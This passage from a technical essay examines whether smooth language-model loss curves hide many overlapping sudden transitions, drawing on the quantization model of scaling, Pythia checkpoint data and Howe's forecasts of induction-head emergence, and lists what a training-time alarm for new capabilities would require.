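The Pythia models come closest to a controlled comparison across sizes, because they all saw the same text in the same order. But Urdshals and colleagues used smaller sampling steps and shorter chains for the larger models, so the measurement changed along with the size. The architecture doesn't scale evenly either. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* notes that Pythia-1B has 16 layers, while the next smaller and next larger models both have 24. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads begin to form, but this result covers only one early transition and doesn't show whether later ones overlap.

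### Why a smooth curve might consist of many sudden changes

Kangaslahti and colleagues support their argument for hidden breakthroughs with a 2019 result from Saxe and colleagues, who showed in simple networks that many transitions can add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues also cite a conjecture by Nanda and colleagues that "phase transitions are everywhere".

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a model with numbers. (Quantization here means that knowledge comes in separate units. It has nothing to do with rounding parameters.) They make three assumptions:

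1. What a network has to learn divides into discrete units, called quanta, such as a fact or a simple algorithm. The network has either learned a quantum or it hasn't.
2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The share of examples that need the k-th quantum falls as a power law, in proportion to 1/k^(α+1).

If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it, then after the network has learned n quanta, the loss still to be removed is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta it has not yet learned, which is roughly n^(−α). Each quantum lowers the loss in a jump, but the jumps soon become so small that the total loss follows a smooth power law. Larger networks have room for more quanta, and longer training gives them time to learn rarer ones.

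Michaud and colleagues tested the mechanism on an artificial dataset with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to compute whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. The most common subtask appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss declined smoothly. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers built the dataset to satisfy their own assumptions.

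The evidence from language models is much weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. The loss dropped at one particular size for some tokens, but for most it improved at several sizes, and the researchers suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta. That may be true, but the loss would also improve gradually if there were no quanta. Because the comparison is between models of different sizes, it also doesn't show when any one model learned anything.

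### How quickly overlap hides equal steps

How close together do sudden changes have to be before nobody can see them? Take a model that learns many skills, each of which lowers the loss by one unit along the same S-shaped curve:

loss still to be removed = 1 / (1 + e^((t − t₀)/w))

Here t is the training step, t₀ is the midpoint of the drop, and w sets how long the drop takes. The width of the drop is the number of steps between 90% and 10% of its height, which is 4.39w.

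Now let the midpoints come at regular intervals of d steps. The total loss then falls by one unit every d steps on average. Its slope swings above and below this average by a fraction of about

2x / sinh x, where x = 2π²w/d

For large x, sinh x is about half of eˣ, so the swing shrinks exponentially as the drops move closer together, even though each drop stays as sharp as before. When the drops are two widths apart, where the formula is only approximate, each one is easy to see. The loss falls 2.2 times as fast as average at each midpoint and about a fifth as fast as average halfway between. At a spacing of one width, the swing is 20%. At half a width, it is 0.45%, which would disappear in the noise of almost any real measurement.

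Regular spacing is the most favourable case for blurring, though. If the midpoints fall at random, some bunch together and others leave gaps. The standard deviation of the slope, as a fraction of its average, is then

√(d / 6w)

This fades far more slowly.

| Average number of drops per width | Swing with regular timing | Typical variation with random timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 86% |
| 2 | 0.45% | 61% |
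| 4 | 0.0001% | 43% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9% |
| 10,000 | Practically zero | 0.9% |

If drops occur at random times, reducing the variation to 1% takes more than 7,000 drops per width. A visibly smooth curve would therefore need either a huge number of overlapping transitions or transitions that occur at fairly regular intervals.

However, in the random case the curve can stay uneven long after its transitions have stopped being separate, because a bump is usually several small transitions that happen to coincide. Someone looking for one new ability behind the bump would find several unrelated ones, each too small to explain it alone.

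A single large transition can stand out even if it accounts for a small part of the total improvement, provided that everything around it is much smaller. For its steepest point to be five standard deviations above the random background, it has to be about 3.9√N times the size of an ordinary drop, where N is the number of drops per width. That is 39 times as large with 100 drops per width and 390 times as large with 10,000, but the latter is still only 4% of the loss that the ordinary drops remove over the same period. The formation of induction heads may be an example, since its bump is visible in otherwise smooth loss curves.

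### What the quantization model leaves open

Whether transitions stay separate depends almost entirely on how long each quantum takes to learn. The quantization model gives a rule for when each quantum arrives, but not for how long learning it takes.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time needed to learn a quantum may be inversely proportional to how often it is needed. If the most common quantum takes T steps, the k-th most common would take T·k^(α+1). They measured α at about 0.083 from the first six Pythia sizes. At that value, the model would learn the thousandth quantum after about 1,770T steps and the next about 1.9T steps later.

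Suppose first that every drop lasts half of T, no matter how late it comes. Then no two drops would overlap, even among the rarest quanta, though each drop would be very small.

Suppose instead that each drop lasts a tenth as long as the training before it. This assumption seems more natural, because a network sees few examples of a rare skill, so both the wait before the drop and the drop itself should take longer. The drops would begin to overlap at about the eleventh quantum, and around the thousandth, about 92 would be in progress at once. In a run that reached the thousandth quantum, transitions would be separate for less than 1% of training.

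That picture would explain why the best-known transitions come so early and why the small transformer's long last stage has no obvious content. It also suggests that a larger model trained on more data would keep the early transitions where they were and add more and more overlapping ones at the end. But the assumed tenth is invented for illustration, and a different value would move the start of the overlap a long way.

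The quantization model's timing rule is also in doubt. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which loss falls with the same exponent for both. Equal exponents imply that skills arrive at a steady rate instead of more and more slowly. If each skill also starts only after the previous one is learned, as the name suggests, transitions could stay separate however many there were. The paper doesn't claim that the Domino model fully describes real scaling either.

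Whether transitions blur therefore depends on how their sizes, durations and arrival times are distributed. Michaud and colleagues clustered a language model's gradients to estimate how often it uses different skills. Their tentative estimate roughly follows a power law. Nobody has measured the durations and arrival times in a large model.

### How an alarm would go wrong

When regular drops are half a width apart, the slope never strays more than 0.45% from its average, so no alarm threshold is useful even though the model is constantly going through sharp transitions. An alarm with a threshold slightly above the average change never goes off, and one with a threshold slightly below it goes off at every checkpoint.

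Drift causes the same problem even without transitions. The LLC of the larger Pythia models rose throughout the measured range, so a threshold below its usual rise would produce repeated false alarms. Subtracting a running average first removes the trend, but it also removes slow transitions. It also doesn't help when the trend changes speed, for example because a developer lowers the learning rate.

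Damaged checkpoints, like unstable training, can cause jumps that have nothing to do with learning. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* reports a defect in the public checkpoint of Pythia-1B at step 116,000 and therefore excludes the measurements from there to step 121,000. Such a defect could easily make a landscape measure change suddenly and then return just as suddenly.

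An alarm cannot detect changes between checkpoints. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), which used 19 of Pythia-1.4B's 154 checkpoints, reports that there is no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, where Aoyama and colleagues' formula places the onset of induction heads. The next checkpoint after step 512 is at step 1,000. The formation of induction heads, the best-documented transition in language models, therefore begins and largely finishes within two checkpoint intervals in Pythia, the most widely used public training record.

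Sparse checkpoints can hide jumps as well as create false ones. If equal drops occur exactly one checkpoint interval apart, every interval contains the same change, so even sharp steps look like a straight line. More frequent measurements would reveal the steps, but a longer record with the same spacing would not.

### Whether anyone has predicted a transition

In their survey, Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence for detecting transitions with the LLC is "largely retrospective", meaning that researchers find a change after training and match it to a known event. They add that nobody has yet shown that the method can predict a transition. The cases in the table are consistent with this. Jithendrakumar's count ran during training, but it counted changes that had already occurred.

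Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, provides a partial counterexample from outside LLC research by predicting when induction would appear in small transformers. The early sign is the previous-token head, which has to form before an induction head can work.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seeds, on an artificial language with repeated passages. An alarm went off when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token reached a score of 0.10. The ability to copy from earlier in the text counted as present once its measured advantage reached 2 nats in two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400, a median of 975 steps after the alarm.

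Howe searched for the loss threshold that worked best in hindsight. It ranked the runs from earliest to latest as well as the attention score did, with a rank correlation of 0.977 for both, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, when the transition was already under way. Most studies of landscape measures report a high correlation between a signal and an event, which doesn't show that the signal gives useful warning.

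Howe also trained models that couldn't learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. An alarm in one of these runs would be false by construction. After fixing the forecasting rule, Howe tested it on new runs:

| Test | Arrivals inside the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds, same settings | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
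| Wider model, fewer repetitions | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate, with a proportional rule | 5 of 5 | 0 |

The fixed delay of 975 steps had failed, so the last test needed a different rule. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the delay about 2.3 times as long, but across 80 runs the alarm came at a fairly steady fraction of the time to the transition, with a median of 84%. The proportional rule therefore predicts the transition at about 1.19 times the step at which the alarm went off.

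The most important result is that the alarm gave false positives in a language Howe designed to make attending to the previous token useful even without induction. It went off in all ten runs where induction could not form. Ordinary text probably resembles this language more than the first one, because knowing the last two words usually helps predict the next. Requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same checkpoint removed all ten false alarms, but researchers can only add such a condition once they know the mechanism and how to test for the behaviour.

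This is good evidence that transitions can be predictable within a single run. It doesn't contradict the survey's judgement of the LLC, because Howe didn't use the LLC. But the evidence comes from one researcher's preprint about one ability in two-layer models. Howe also lists obstacles to using the method on frontier models, including that most worrying capabilities have no known precursors.

In a second experiment, Howe tested a probe of the internals of small networks that showed grokking. The probe could be used without specifying which skill to detect. It gave 34,200 steps of warning in validation, but failed its confirmation test by producing false alarms in new runs. It had mainly detected the changes Howe had made to the training. An LLC alarm could fail in the same way, since the LLC also responds to training settings.

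Public checkpoints don't show whether the forecasts work in larger models. At 1.07 billion tokens, the Pythia models that Howe examined had strong previous-token heads but almost no induction. By the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion tokens, they had both. In OLMo-2, the previous-token head had formed at 1 billion tokens but the model couldn't copy, and the next measurement came at 21 billion. The order supports Howe's account, but one run per set-up and such widely spaced checkpoints aren't enough to test a forecast of the exact step.

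Aoyama and colleagues' formula is another kind of prediction, which one could apply before training starts. In the six set-ups that they repeated with three seeds, the onset varied little. But they fitted the formula to the runs it describes, and it predicts the same onset for every seed. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Snell and colleagues, who fine-tuned small models to forecast whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. That forecast concerns which models will have the ability, so it doesn't show at which step to inspect a run.

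### What an alarm would need

Barez and colleagues outline a procedure for acting on such signals. Developers measure a quantity at checkpoints, having decided in advance what range is acceptable and what to do if the measurement falls outside it. If it does, they change the data or the training, perhaps after returning to an earlier checkpoint, and then test whether the problem has gone. No published system carries out all of these steps at scale.

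For an alarm based on a landscape measure, the cases above suggest more specific requirements:

1. It can use only past checkpoints. The boundary rule of Hoogland and colleagues smooths the curve using later ones, so it would need a new version and a new test of whether it still finds the same stages.

2. Developers must take several measurements within the duration of one transition. They don't know this duration beforehand, but they can save checkpoints often and measure the extra ones only when something looks unusual. This recovers the details of a change, though not the time already lost.

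3. The threshold has to allow for the normal trend and for noise. Repeating the estimate at a single checkpoint would show how much it varies when the model hasn't changed at all. For landscape measures, the sampler's settings must also stay the same throughout the run.

4. The developers need runs in which the transition cannot happen. Without them, they can't measure the rate of false alarms. Howe's final rules produced none in 33 such runs, which still leaves room for a true rate of up to about 9% at the usual 95% confidence level. A company training its largest model normally has one run and no blocked version to compare it with.

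5. The warning time has to appear alongside the success rate, since a rule can detect every transition and still go off too late for anyone to respond.

6. The alarm needs a new test whenever the training settings change. In Howe's grokking experiments, the forecaster that best avoided false alarms gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under the original settings. Under altered settings, its warning time collapsed.

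7. Someone has to be able to find out what changed. A rise in a whole-model LLC doesn't identify a skill, so the developers would need a set of behavioural tests, or measurements of separate components, ready to run on the flagged checkpoint. If dozens of transitions are in progress at that point, they would also need a way to decide which ones deserve attention.
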